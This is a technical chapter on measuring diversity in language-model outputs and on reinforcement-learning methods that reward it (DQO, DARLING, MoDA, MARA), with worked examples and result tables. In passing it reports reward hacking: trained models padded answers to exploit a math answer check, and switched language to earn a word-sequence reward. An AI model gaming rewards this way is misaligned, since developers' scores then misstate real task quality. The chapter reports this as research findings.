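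### Axioms for a diversity measure

Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, proposed three conditions, or axioms, for any measure based on pairwise distances:

- **Monotonicity:** if some distances grow and none shrink, the score must rise.
- **Uniqueness:** replacing a duplicate with an item not yet in the set must raise the score.
- **Continuity:** a tiny change in the distances must not make the score jump.

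They checked 14 existing measures, and none met all three requirements. Mean distance fails uniqueness because replacing one of the ten answers in the two opposed groups with an orthogonal answer adds a new idea but lowers the mean distance from 1.11 to 1.09.

This failure can matter even if real embeddings are not opposed. Mironov and Prokhorenkova placed 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. Stacking four points on each corner gave a mean distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while a configuration that people would call more diverse scored 0.71. Maximising mean distance pushes points to the edge of the available space and leaves the middle empty. Chen and colleagues saw similar clustering when they rewarded a model for mean distance between city recommendations (see the next section).

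The Vendi Score and the determinant fail both monotonicity and uniqueness. In the table, going from two orthogonal groups to two opposed groups increases 25 distances and reduces none, yet the Vendi Score falls from 2 to 1. The determinant can fail even when all cosines are positive. Suppose three answers have pairwise cosines of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Raising the 0.2 to 0.3 makes two of the answers more alike, but the determinant increases from 0.278 to 0.312. The third answer starts close to the plane of the other two, and bringing those two together moves it further out of that plane, which increases the volume the three answers span.

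Adding the identity matrix corrects this case but does not remove the problem. If the same cosine rises from 0.1 to 0.2, det(L + I) still increases, from 6.36 to 6.39.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that meet all three axioms. One of them, MultiDimVolume, finds the largest product of pairwise distances among subsets of each size from 2 to k, and adds these products together. No fast way to compute it for large sets is known, but 16 answers have only 65,536 subsets, so a computer could check them all. They did not test either measure in a practical application. The axioms also don't cover how the distances are calculated, so a measure that satisfies them would still understate the diversity of two different plots if an embedding placed them close together.

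### Counting meanings

Another approach is to group answers that mean the same thing and use the number of groups as the score. Jain and colleagues link every pair of answers that a language model judges to be equivalent, and answers joined by a chain of links belong to the same group. For the equation 2⁸ = 4ˣ, rewriting 4 as 2² and taking logarithms of both sides count as different strategies.

Grouping answers through chains of links can hide differences. If the judge links answer A to B, and B to C, all three become one group even if it judged A and C to be different. A single vague answer can therefore merge two distinct ideas. The number of groups also depends on the judge applying a suitable criterion for what makes answers different.

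Language models can also give graded ratings. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a small OpenAI model to rate how much pairs of stories overlapped in concept and theme. They sampled 32 pairs from each set because comparing every pair would have been expensive.

The diversity of computer programs can be measured without a judge. Shypula and colleagues ran each generated program on a fixed list of test inputs and counted two programs as different if any of their outputs differed. This test does not count differences in variable names or formatting, as intended, but it also does not count differences in method, so two programs that sort a list in different ways are treated as the same.

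### Requiring quality as well as difference

Strings of random words share almost no phrases, so they score close to 1 on distinct-n and close to 0 on self-BLEU, both of which indicate high diversity. Guo, Shang and Clavel warn that noisy or irrelevant text can also raise diversity scores based on embeddings.

Shypula and colleagues responded by giving credit only for outputs that are both usable and different. Their simplest version, for programs, is

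effective diversity = (number of different valid outputs) / (number of outputs drawn)

A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and always returns a result. For stories, they multiply the dissimilarity of each pair by both stories' quality ratings, which range from 0 to 1:

d(a, b) = V(a) · V(b) · ( 1 − similarity(a, b) )

One study compared base models, which have had only their initial training, with models trained further on preferences. It used 108 open-ended programming tasks, with 32 outputs per task, and 100 story prompts. The base models were more diverse on measures that ignore quality, which were embedding distance for programs and judged dissimilarity for stories. When the measures took quality into account, the preference-trained models were more diverse for both programs and stories.

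This reversal depends heavily on the weight given to quality. Two stories rated 0.3 for quality keep 9% of their dissimilarity, while two rated 0.8 keep 64%. Preference training produced a larger number of different valid programs per 32 attempts, mainly because more of the programs were valid. Among valid programs alone, preference-trained models produced more repeats than models trained only to imitate examples.

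For most of the programming comparisons, the paper used a pairwise version of the measure, because the simple ratio is hard to compare between sets of different sizes. As printed, the pairwise formula gives the full distance of 1 to a pair with one working program and one that crashes. Ten copies of a working program therefore score 0, but five copies of it and five programs that crash score 0.56. The simple ratio gives both sets 0.1, which better describes what a user would receive. The story formula avoids this problem because a quality rating of zero reduces the pair's distance to zero.

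Studies of mathematics and code often use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong. With three correct attempts out of ten, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. For tasks with graded scores, researchers may instead report the best score among k attempts.

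Random text does not raise a model's pass@k, but pass@k measures variety only indirectly. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With four independent attempts, the first model reaches 94% and the second stays at 50%. The gap shows that the first model's attempts vary between right and wrong, but its correct attempts may all use the same method. A model that solves every problem at the first attempt also has a perfect pass@k, however repetitive its solutions are.

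### Agreement with human judgement

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether automatic measures can detect differences in content when the wording always varies. They asked crowd workers to write five responses with different content, then to pick one and rephrase it five times. For each of three tasks, this produced 100 sets with varied content and 100 sets in which only the wording varied. Other workers rated the diversity of every set.

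The table shows, as a rank correlation, how well each measure separated the two kinds of set. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Embedding distance (Sentence-BERT) | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Human raters did best on all three tasks, but their lead over embeddings was small for replies to comments. The embedding models date from 2020 or earlier, so the gap may be different for newer ones.

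The ranking changed when Tevet and Berant varied temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses unlikely words. Distinct-n followed temperature more closely than human ratings did, which suggests that temperature mainly changes wording. A better distinct-n score at a higher temperature may therefore reflect little new content.

Human ratings have their own weaknesses. In pilot tests, people gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but badly written, so the researchers asked workers to rate the quality of one response first and then ignore quality when judging diversity. In the temperature test, ratings of a whole set worked better than averaged ratings of pairs, even though the pairwise ratings cost three times as much. This is a reason for some caution about measures that ask a language model to compare answers in pairs.

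In the more recent study by Jain and colleagues, raters compared pairs of GPT-4o answers without guidance on which differences to look for. Language models given task-specific definitions reached correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the raters' majority judgement. The correlation was 0.78 for embedding distance, 0.63 for vocabulary difference, and 0.60 for a classifier trained to detect meaningful differences. It was only 0.28 for compression, perhaps because very short answers contain little to compress.

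The advantage of language-model judges varied by task type. For creative writing, two of the three judges scored 0.67 and 0.74, below the 0.79 for embedding distance, while the third scored 0.87. People also agreed with one another least often on creative writing. Each task type had only 15 pairs, so a few judgements could change the ranking.

The test may also overstate the judges' accuracy. For two of every three pairs, the researchers had instructed GPT-4o to vary its answers in the way their task definitions describe, and the judges looked for the same kind of differences. Differences that arise without such instructions may be harder to recognise. The researchers left mathematics out of the test because several annotators said they could not follow the solutions.

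### Matching the measure to the task

The best diversity measure for one task can reward errors in another. When Jain and colleagues asked models for five "different" responses to factual questions with a single correct answer, the models gave about two different answers on average, at most one of which could be right. A count of distinct answers would score this as an improvement. On mathematics problems, the same general request did not produce different solution strategies, but asking explicitly for different strategies produced two or three.

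The choice of measure also affects whether diversity seems to reduce quality. When Jain and colleagues compared vocabulary difference with scores from a general reward model, more diverse GPT-4o answers scored clearly lower. The trade-off almost disappeared when they counted task-relevant differences and graded each answer against a checklist written for its prompt. Part of the apparent loss of quality may therefore come from measures that count irrelevant changes as diversity. But the checklist grades ran only from 1 to 5, which may be too coarse to detect a small loss.

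Task-specific measures need a person or program to identify the task. The larger commercial models sorted prompts into eight types with 82% to 86% accuracy, while two small open models were 56% and 46% accurate. Jain and colleagues avoided this source of error in their evaluation by taking categories from the prompt's source or from human labels. An automatic diversity term could not rely on having such labels for every new prompt.

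Even a correct task label may be too broad. Rios-Sialer argues that the people affected by a system should choose which features matter and how to score them. In the stories about a nurse, these features included the nurse's gender and the type of relationship. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote more same-sex relationships when the opening of a story made the nurse male than when it made the nurse female or left the gender open. A single score for the whole collection could miss this link. To measure it, someone has to suspect beforehand that the two features are linked. A diversity term built on the chosen features would also do nothing to increase variety in features that nobody had listed.

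## Rewards for differences within a group of answers

A diversity measure gives one score to a set of answers, but training raises or lowers the probability of each answer separately. A diversity term for a language model therefore needs a rule for dividing that score among the answers. GRPO is a convenient starting point because it already samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards.

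### One training step

The policy generates k answers to one prompt. A reward model or an automatic check scores each answer's quality, and a second calculation scores how much it differs from the other k − 1. The training program combines the two scores into a reward and subtracts the group's average reward. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

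Suppose a model gives eight answers to a mathematics problem. Six are correct and use algebra, one is correct and uses geometry, and one is wrong. Quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer's difference score is the share of the other seven answers that take another approach. This is 2/7 for each algebra answer and 1 for both the geometry answer and the wrong one. The table shows each answer's reward minus the group average under five ways of combining the scores.

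| Reward | Each algebra answer | Geometry answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | +0.13 | +0.13 | −0.88 |
| Quality + 0.5 × difference | +0.04 | +0.39 | −0.61 |
| Quality + 2 × difference | −0.23 | +1.20 | +0.20 |
| Quality × difference | −0.05 | +0.66 | −0.34 |
| Quality + 2 × difference, with difference counted only for correct answers | +0.02 | +1.45 | −1.55 |

Scoring on quality alone gives algebra and geometry the same reward, so algebra gets six times as much reinforcement in total. The other four rules all favour geometry. With these numbers, when the rule adds the two scores, any weight on difference above about 1.6 also makes the wrong answer more likely.

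Multiplication prevents this if wrong answers score zero, but it protects less when quality is scored on a scale. Suppose seven answers to a factual question are identical, correct and worth 0.9, while the eighth is wrong and worth 0.3. Each correct answer differs from only one of the other seven, so it gets 0.9 × 1/7, or 0.13. The wrong answer differs from all seven, so it gets the full 0.30. Adding the difference score with a weight of 0.1 would instead give each correct answer 0.91 and the wrong one 0.40. Plain multiplication has no weight that a developer could reduce for such questions. It also needs positive quality scores, because if every score is negative, the most distinctive answers get the largest penalties.

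### Rewarding the volume that an answer adds

Chen and colleagues add the two scores in a method called Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO). Their diversity score is log det(L + I), which grows with the volume that the answers' embeddings span. Giving this score to every answer in the group would make training noisy, since an answer would get credit for variety that came from the others. They therefore give answer i the reward

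r(x, yᵢ) + α · log[ det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) ]

where L₋ᵢ is the similarity matrix without answer i. The fraction measures how much the answer adds to the spread of the group. Subtracting the score of the other answers in this way reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update.

For example, if three of four answers have the same embedding and the fourth is orthogonal to them, the fourth gets a diversity credit of 0.69 and the others get 0.29 each. Chen and colleagues prove that the credit always lies between 0 and log(1 + k). For embeddings of length 1, the exact range is narrower, from log(1 + 1/k) for an answer identical to all the others to log 2 for an answer orthogonal to them all. With groups of four, that is 0.22 to 0.69. The quality rewards are divided by an observed maximum, so the highest are about 1. With α at 1, a fully distinctive answer can therefore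 earn as much as a repeated answer whose quality reward is almost 0.5 higher.

The paper also derives an ideal distribution over groups of answers. When α equals β, a group's probability is proportional to the squared volume spanned by its embeddings, each of which is lengthened if its answer has a high reward or a high probability under the reference model. A language model that writes its answers independently usually cannot match this distribution, because no answer depends on the others. It can only make repeats less frequent by spreading its probability over many answers.

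### What DQO changed

In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues compared the determinant with average pairwise distance. They trained a model to recommend a city to visit, with a reason, and sampled 100 answers from each version.

| Training | Cities recommended in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Reward alone | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Pairwise-distance term | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
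| Determinant term | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven other cities once each |

Both diversity terms ended the near-total repetition of Tokyo. Pairwise distance produced two dominant cities, as expected, since two well-separated groups can satisfy that measure. The determinant produced eleven cities, but seven of them appeared only once, so the count overstates its lead. If the counts are treated as probabilities, two recommendations differ 6% of the time with reward alone, 62% with pairwise distance and 71% with the determinant.

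The main experiments used small models. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned to follow instructions from Dolly, a collection of written requests, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen math model learned to solve GSM8K problems. A reward model scored quality on both tasks. A simple answer check would normally be enough for GSM8K, but models trained with DQO exploited it by padding their answers, as a later section describes.

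The table compares DQO with training on reward alone and with the entropy bonus of Yao and colleagues. Quality is a reward-model score on Dolly and a percentage on GSM8K. Distinct-4 is calculated over ten answers per prompt.

| Training | Dolly distinct-4 | Dolly, one answer | Dolly, best of ten | GSM8K distinct-4 | GSM8K pass@1 | GSM8K pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 | 0.32 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
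| Entropy bonus | 0.75 | 4.71 | 7.70 | 0.38 | 77.0 | 92.6 |
| DQO | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.74 | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |

On Dolly, DQO raised variety a little without lowering quality, while the entropy bonus raised variety more but made the answers worse. On GSM8K, the model trained with the entropy bonus solved slightly more problems than the one trained with DQO, though its wording was less varied. A third method, which gives extra reward to unlikely answers, did about as well as DQO on Dolly. On GSM8K, it raised distinct-4 to 0.86, but the model solved only 80.4% of the problems in ten attempts, fewer than the model trained on reward alone.

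Most of the paper's diversity measures count words, so they cannot establish that DQO produced new ideas. A small human study gives some direct evidence. For each of 18 prompts, participants compared four answers from DQO with four from the reward-only model and rated which set was more diverse, where 0.5 meant a tie and 1 a clear preference for DQO. Ratings averaged 0.66 and never fell below 0.5.

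GPT-4o-mini, which also judged the sets, described how some short stories by the two models differed. Many of the reward-only model's stories opened with an older woman pausing. The characters in the DQO model's stories had different professions, but they tended to be retired people looking back on their lives. GPT-4o-mini rated these stories as highly diverse, though a reader who wanted different plots might disagree.

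### How sensitive DQO is to its settings

On GSM8K, raising the weight α from 1 to 5 increased distinct-4 from 0.42 to 0.62 without reducing accuracy. On Dolly, raising it from 1 to 2 increased distinct-4 from 0.69 to 0.82 but lowered the quality of a single answer from 5.92 to 5.42, below the 5.65 that training on reward alone achieved.

Group size also affected diversity. On Dolly, distinct-4 was 0.62 with two answers per prompt, slightly lower than with no diversity term, and 0.79 with eight. Larger groups take more compute because the model has to write every answer. Chen and colleagues found that the diversity calculation itself barely changed the time per training step.

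The largest failure came from a setting that might look like a technical detail, the weight of the identity matrix in det(L + I). Reducing it to 0.1 on Dolly had the following effect, with α at 1 and groups of four:

| Weight of the identity matrix | Distinct-4 | Quality, one answer | Quality, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 6.56 | 8.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 6.72 | 8.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 3.44 | 6.38 |

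These quality scores are comparable only with one another, since the main results give 5.92 for the setting in the first row.

The formula for the credit explains the collapse. A fully distinctive answer earns 0.47 more than a complete repeat at an identity weight of 1, 0.85 more at 0.5, and 2.12 more at 0.1. The best quality reward is only about 1, so at a weight of 0.1 the reward for being different exceeds the whole range of the quality reward. Reducing the identity weight from 1 to 0.1 therefore has much the same effect as multiplying α by 4.5. Halving α reduced the damage, and quality was 6.04 instead of 3.44.

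The middle row is more encouraging, because variety and quality both improved. But there is no sign in the first two rows of the collapse in the third, so a developer who saw both scores rise could easily go too far. With α at 2, lowering the identity weight from 1 to 0.1 also reduced GSM8K accuracy from 76.7% to 63.5%.

### Rewarding different meanings

DQO depends on an embedding to place different answers far apart. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the embedding distance with a classifier that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. Their method, Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING), scores each answer by the share of the other answers that the classifier judges distinct from it, then multiplies this score by the quality reward. In their example, two of four jokes about programming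 rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each of these differs from two of the other three jokes and scores 2/3, while the remaining two score 1.

This reward counteracts the drift towards already common answers. If mode i has quality rᵢ and probability pᵢ, another answer falls outside it with probability 1 − pᵢ. The mode's average reward is therefore

rᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

and it shrinks as the mode becomes more common. If the KL penalty is ignored and the classifier is always right, the distribution stops changing when all the surviving modes earn the same amount. In the earlier example of four stories, one worth 0.91 and three worth 0.90, that happens when the best story has 25.6% of the probability and the others have 24.8% each. A KL penalty with a β of 0.001 and no diversity term gave the best story 99.99%.

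A story worth 0.50 would disappear from this mixture because it could receive no more than 0.50, even as the only one of its kind in a group, while the four good stories receive about 0.68. An entropy bonus would still leave the story some probability.

Li and colleagues, most of them at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight answers per prompt. These models are much larger than the ones DQO was tested on, but they are still experimental versions. The table shows results on three tests. NoveltyBench measures how many distinct answers a model gives to prompts with many acceptable answers. AlpacaEval measures instruction following as a win rate, judged by GPT-4o. EQ-Bench rates creative writing, judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

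| Model | Distinct answers | Win rate (%) | Creative-writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B before training | 5.28 | 31.9 | 636 |
| 8B with GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7 | 659 |
| 8B with DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2 | 905 |
| 70B before training | 2.95 | 44.6 | 737 |
| 70B with GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3 | 1261 |
| 70B with DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4 | 1531 |

The gain in distinct answers is large, but the test was not independent of the training. The researchers trained their classifier on the same human judgements used to train NoveltyBench's, so a model rewarded for satisfying one would be expected to do well with the other. The higher creative-writing rating does not have this problem, and the judge most often preferred DARLING's stories for their originality and avoidance of cliché.

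Part of DARLING's quality gain over GRPO seems to come from a change in how rewards are scaled. GRPO normally divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, which can magnify tiny and unreliable differences. DARLING leaves out this step, whereas the GRPO models in the table kept it. When Li and colleagues removed it from GRPO as well, the smaller model's win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, more than half of the way to DARLING's 55.2%. On a separate creative-writing test, the same change raised GRPO from 61.1% to 68.1%, almost level with DARLING's 68.8%. GRPO without the division still gave only 2.28 distinct answers, compared with DARLING's 5.49, so the change alone does not explain the gain in variety. It did contribute, since DARLING gave only 3.35 distinct answers when the division was left in.

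One of the paper's examples shows what the classifier can miss. A user asks for a single online shop for a leather wallet and says that no reasoning is needed. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" all four times. The DARLING version offers a wider choice, suggesting Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but it adds a sales pitch each time even though the user asked for no explanation. The paper treats the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because their reasons differ.

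### Gains in mathematics

For mathematics, Li and colleagues collected solutions from eight models, had Llama-3.3-70B label which pairs were equivalent, and trained a smaller model on the labels to recognise different solutions. An automatic check supplied the quality reward, so wrong answers scored zero however unusual they were.

They then trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters on 10,000 problems and tested them on four sets of competition problems. The table gives the smaller model's average results.

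| 4-billion-parameter model | pass@1 (%) | pass@128 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.3 | 50.2 |
| GRPO | 23.4 | 53.4 |
| GRPO with a reward for new four-word sequences | 22.5 | 54.5 |
| DARLING | 26.9 | 61.0 |

The larger model scored 1.9 percentage points higher with DARLING than with GRPO at one attempt, and 10.2 points higher at 128. On problems from HMMT, a student competition and the hardest of the four sets, the smaller model scored 27.1% at 128 attempts before training, 26.7% after GRPO and 39.2% after DARLING. This suggests that the diversity term helped training find solutions that GRPO alone did not reach, although those solutions need not use more varied methods.

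In mathematics, rewarding new word sequences instead of new meanings lowered single-attempt accuracy, partly because the model earned the reward by changing language or commenting on the problem's difficulty. On the general prompts, the same reward matched DARLING's quality but produced 3.59 distinct answers, compared with DARLING's 5.49.

### Adding and multiplying in practice

Li and colleagues also tested an additive version of DARLING on the 8-billion-parameter model. They first rescaled the quality and difference scores to the same average and spread so that neither could dominate.

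| Reward | Win rate (%) | Creative writing (%) | Hard prompts (%) | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 48.7 | 61.1 | 33.9 | 2.08 |
| Quality + difference | 53.2 | 69.2 | 32.7 | 5.23 |
| Quality × difference | 55.2 | 68.8 | 31.1 | 5.49 |

Adding the two scores worked about as well as multiplying them, and the margins of error overlap on creative writing and hard prompts. On hard prompts, both methods scored slightly below rewarding quality alone, but these differences are also within the margins of error. The researchers chose multiplication mainly because it needs no weight. Addition did much worse in a later experiment where the two scores had different scales and the weight was too high.

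### Numbered roles and a quality gate

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports that experiment and introduces a method called Mode-Conditioned Diversity Alignment (MoDA). During training, the model answers each prompt six times, each time with a different extra instruction, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The numbers have no meaning at first. Each answer earns a reward for differing from the other five, which encourages the model to develop a distinct kind of answer for each role. Without a role number, the model is meant to give its ordinary single answer, which suits questions with only one correct answer.

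The difference score is half the cosine distance between an answer and its nearest neighbour in the group. In a group of six, two identical answers therefore both score zero, even if the other four are far away. This prevents the clustering that average distance allows, because six answers split into two sets of three copies would all score zero.

An answer receives its difference score only if its quality passes a gate. For each prompt, the original model writes five answers in advance and a reward model scores them. The threshold is

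τ = lowest score + a · ( highest score − average score )

where a is a constant that sets how far above the worst answer the gate lies. Answers on either side of the gate also receive a bounded quality reward, and there are separate penalties for excess length, switching language and mentioning the role. The weight on difference is 100, compared with 1 on quality. Once an answer passes the gate, being different therefore counts for far more than being better. MoDA in effect maximises variety among answers that are at least acceptable.

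DQO's basic objective gives every answer in a group the same reward, and *Forty Shades of Blue* criticises DQO for this. However, the version that Chen and colleagues trained divides the credit among the answers.

The table compares versions of MoDA based on Qwen3-8B, with the model's written reasoning switched off. Accuracy is an average over seven general tests, and distance is the average cosine distance between answers to open-ended prompts.

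| Training | Accuracy without roles (%) | Accuracy with roles (%) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 63.2 | 61.8 | 0.131 |
| Difference alone | 61.1 | 10.7 | 0.993 |
| Quality + difference, weight 1 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 0.204 |
| Quality + difference, weight 10 | 64.5 | 5.7 | 0.976 |
| MoDA with one role | 69.0 | 69.9 | 0.239 |
| MoDA with six roles | 73.2 | 71.6 | 0.257 |

Without a gate, a weight of 10 destroyed the model's accuracy when it answered in a role, but with a gate the model remained accurate at a weight of 100. This is good evidence that the gate makes the choice of weight matter less.

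The evidence for the roles is weaker. Using one role for all six answers gave a distance of 0.239, nearly as high as the 0.257 with six different roles, so most of the added variety in this comparison must have come from the reward rather than the different roles. In the main results, MoDA had a much higher distance on the same prompts, 0.482, compared with 0.132 for the original model. Longer training may explain the difference between the two MoDA results, as the main Qwen model was trained for four passes over the data and the models in this comparison for two. No single-role version was trained for four passes, so the roles might matter more later in training.

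In the main results, MoDA raised average accuracy from 62.9% to 73.2%. Much of the gain came from two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, on which the original model did far better when allowed to reason first. When both models reasoned first, MoDA raised the average only from 75.8% to 76.8% and lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 90.3% to 83.9%.

Reasoning also made MoDA's answers much more varied, perhaps too varied. On the open-ended prompts, the average distance between answers was 0.909, so answers to the same question had almost orthogonal embeddings. The paper reports that both quality and diversity rose on these prompts, but its quality figure is the accuracy on the seven general tests, which the model took without role numbers. Nobody graded the open-ended answers themselves. On NoveltyBench, where answers are graded, the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39 as the distance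 rose from 0.258 to 0.800. With reasoning off, the quality score on NoveltyBench rose from 4.58 to 5.47, but quality fell on two tests of scientific ideas.

These tests also compared MoDA with DARLING. With reasoning off, the average distance across four sets of prompts was 0.164 for the original model, 0.229 for DARLING trained on its usual data, 0.312 for DARLING trained on MoDA's data, and 0.419 for MoDA. DARLING therefore increased variety by a measure it was not trained on, but the version trained on MoDA's data lost five points of general accuracy.

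The paper takes its title from the prompt "Name a shade of blue". In 100 answers, MoDA named 40 shades and the original model about 18. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four had obviously similar titles (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*). A count of distinct titles gives this set the highest possible score despite the similarity.

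### Why the incentive weakens

These rewards are strongest when a model has only a few modes. If it has m equally likely modes, two independent answers fall into different ones with probability

1 − 1/m

Going from 2 modes to 4 raises this probability from 0.50 to 0.75. Going from 50 to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99, even though the model has added 50 modes instead of 2.

Under a reward like DARLING's, a new mode also needs higher quality to grow when the model already has many modes. If answers are spread evenly across m modes, each with a quality of 0.9, an answer earns 0.9 × (1 − 1/m) on average. The first answers in a new mode earn almost their full quality because they differ from nearly everything else in their group. The new mode therefore grows only if its quality exceeds about 0.9 × (1 − 1/m), a threshold that rises towards 0.9 as m increases.

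| Existing modes | Chance that two answers differ | Quality a new mode must exceed | Average number of modes in eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 7.7 |

When there are two modes, the reward allows a third that is only half as good, which might be a poor addition. A new mode has to be almost as good as the rest once there are 100, so a small error in the reward model could exclude it. Someone who wants five different story ideas may not notice the difference between 50 modes and 100, but it matters more when many thousands of people send the same request.

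Larger groups help only with some measures. If the reward counts the modes present in a group, doubling the number of modes the model produces from 50 to 100 raises the average count by about 0.3 in a group of eight, but by 20 in a group of 100. The larger group requires the model to write more than twelve times as many answers per prompt. DARLING's score averages over pairs of answers, so its expected value with m modes is 1 − 1/m for any group size.

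Separate roles could avoid some repeats. Six independent answers drawn from six equally likely modes cover four on average, while six roles that each specialise in a different mode would cover all six. But once the six roles differ, varying the answers within a role earns no extra reward.

All of these methods also have to sample an answer before they can reward it. In the earlier example, the reference model used geometry in 0.6% of its solutions. A group of eight would include a geometric solution only about 5% of the time, and training could reinforce geometry only in those groups. An approach that the model never uses earns no reward. *Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges this limit for MoDA and suggests that outside sources of ideas might be needed to overcome it.

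## Methods that seek variety without a diversity term

A diversity reward requires a measure of how much two answers differ, and the model learns to vary whatever that measure detects. Other methods use no such measure and instead change the target distribution, the examples the model imitates, or the prompt.

### Cancelling the reference model's preferences

Under a KL penalty, the target distribution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β), so a rare answer stays rarer than a common one unless its reward is higher. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate how much extra reward the rare answer needs to become as likely as the common one, and add exactly that amount.

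Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), starts with a threshold τ for a good answer. Among the sampled answers that reach the threshold, it picks the one most likely under the reference model as an anchor, z. Each answer y then receives a new reward:

r̄(y) = r(y), if r(y) < τ

r̄(y) = r(z) + β · [ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ], if r(y) ≥ τ

In the earlier example, the reference model solved a problem by algebra 60% of the time and by geometry 0.6% of the time, and both earned a reward of 1. Algebra is the anchor and keeps its reward. Geometry is 100 times less likely, and log 100 is about 4.6, so with a β of 0.001 its reward rises to 1.0046. Before normalisation, the target gives the two methods these weights:

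algebra: 0.6 · exp(1000)

geometry: 0.006 · exp(1004.6) = 0.006 · 100 · exp(1000) = 0.6 · exp(1000)

The odds are now even. A bonus of less than half a percent is enough because a small β magnifies every difference in reward.

The example treats each method as a single answer, but MARA's formula applies to whole texts. If the algebraic solution has 1,000 acceptable wordings and the geometric one has 10, making every text equally likely still gives algebra 99% of the probability. MARA therefore relies on an even spread over good texts being close enough to an even spread over ideas. It also ignores differences in quality above the threshold, because the new reward of every good answer starts from r(z).

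When models were trained to choose 1 or 2 at random, ordinary training nearly always ended with a single number, while many MARA runs gave both about equally often. Each number has essentially one wording in this task. A harder test used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with prompts from real conversations. The table compares GRPO, a related algorithm called RLOO, and MARA's rule added to an RLOO-type algorithm. A reward model not used in training scored quality.

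| Training | Quality | Variety of word sequences | Embedding variety | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved quality and the variety of word sequences, but not variety measured by embeddings. The standard error on the number of distinct answers is about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version shows a clear gain on that measure. Ordinary training had removed very few distinct answers, far fewer than in the DARLING experiments, so MARA had few to restore. GX-Chen and colleagues did not compare MARA with a diversity reward such as DARLING's, so it remains unclear which approach works better.

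MARA was also tested on chemical language models, which write molecules as text. Adding it to REINVENT, a standard reinforcement-learning method for this purpose, produced 4% to 12% more unique high-reward molecules across two tasks and two reward thresholds. Two of the four gains were statistically significant. In one of these comparisons, a count based on larger structural differences fell from 67 to 59, so the additional molecules did not make the collection more varied in structure.

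### Dividing the reward by an outcome's frequency

Sinha and colleagues instead remove the advantage that common outcomes gain during training. Inverse probability scaling divides each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the group:

r̃(o) = r(o) / max( p̂(o), ε )

Here p̂(o) is the share of the group's answers with outcome o, and ε is a floor that prevents extremely large rewards for rare outcomes.

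In the earlier group of eight answers, six were correct by algebra, one was correct by geometry and one was wrong. If the floor is low enough to have no effect, each algebra answer earns 1/0.75, or 1.33, the geometry answer earns 1/0.125, or 8, and the wrong answer earns 0. The six algebra answers together earn 8, the same as the single geometry answer. Subtracting the group average of 2 leaves each algebra answer with −0.67, the geometry answer with +6 and the wrong answer with −2.

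With exact probabilities and many small steps, the adjustable score z_i of outcome i changes at the rate

dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i · Σ r_k

The change stops when p_i = r_i / Σ r_k, so each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Without a KL penalty, the reference model does not affect this solution.

Sinha and colleagues present the scaling as a correction to the learning signal, but the same update results from maximising Σ r_k · log p_k, which falls towards minus infinity if any rewarded outcome loses all its probability. In effect, the method encourages variety much as a diversity term does, but unlike an entropy bonus, it does so only among rewarded outcomes.

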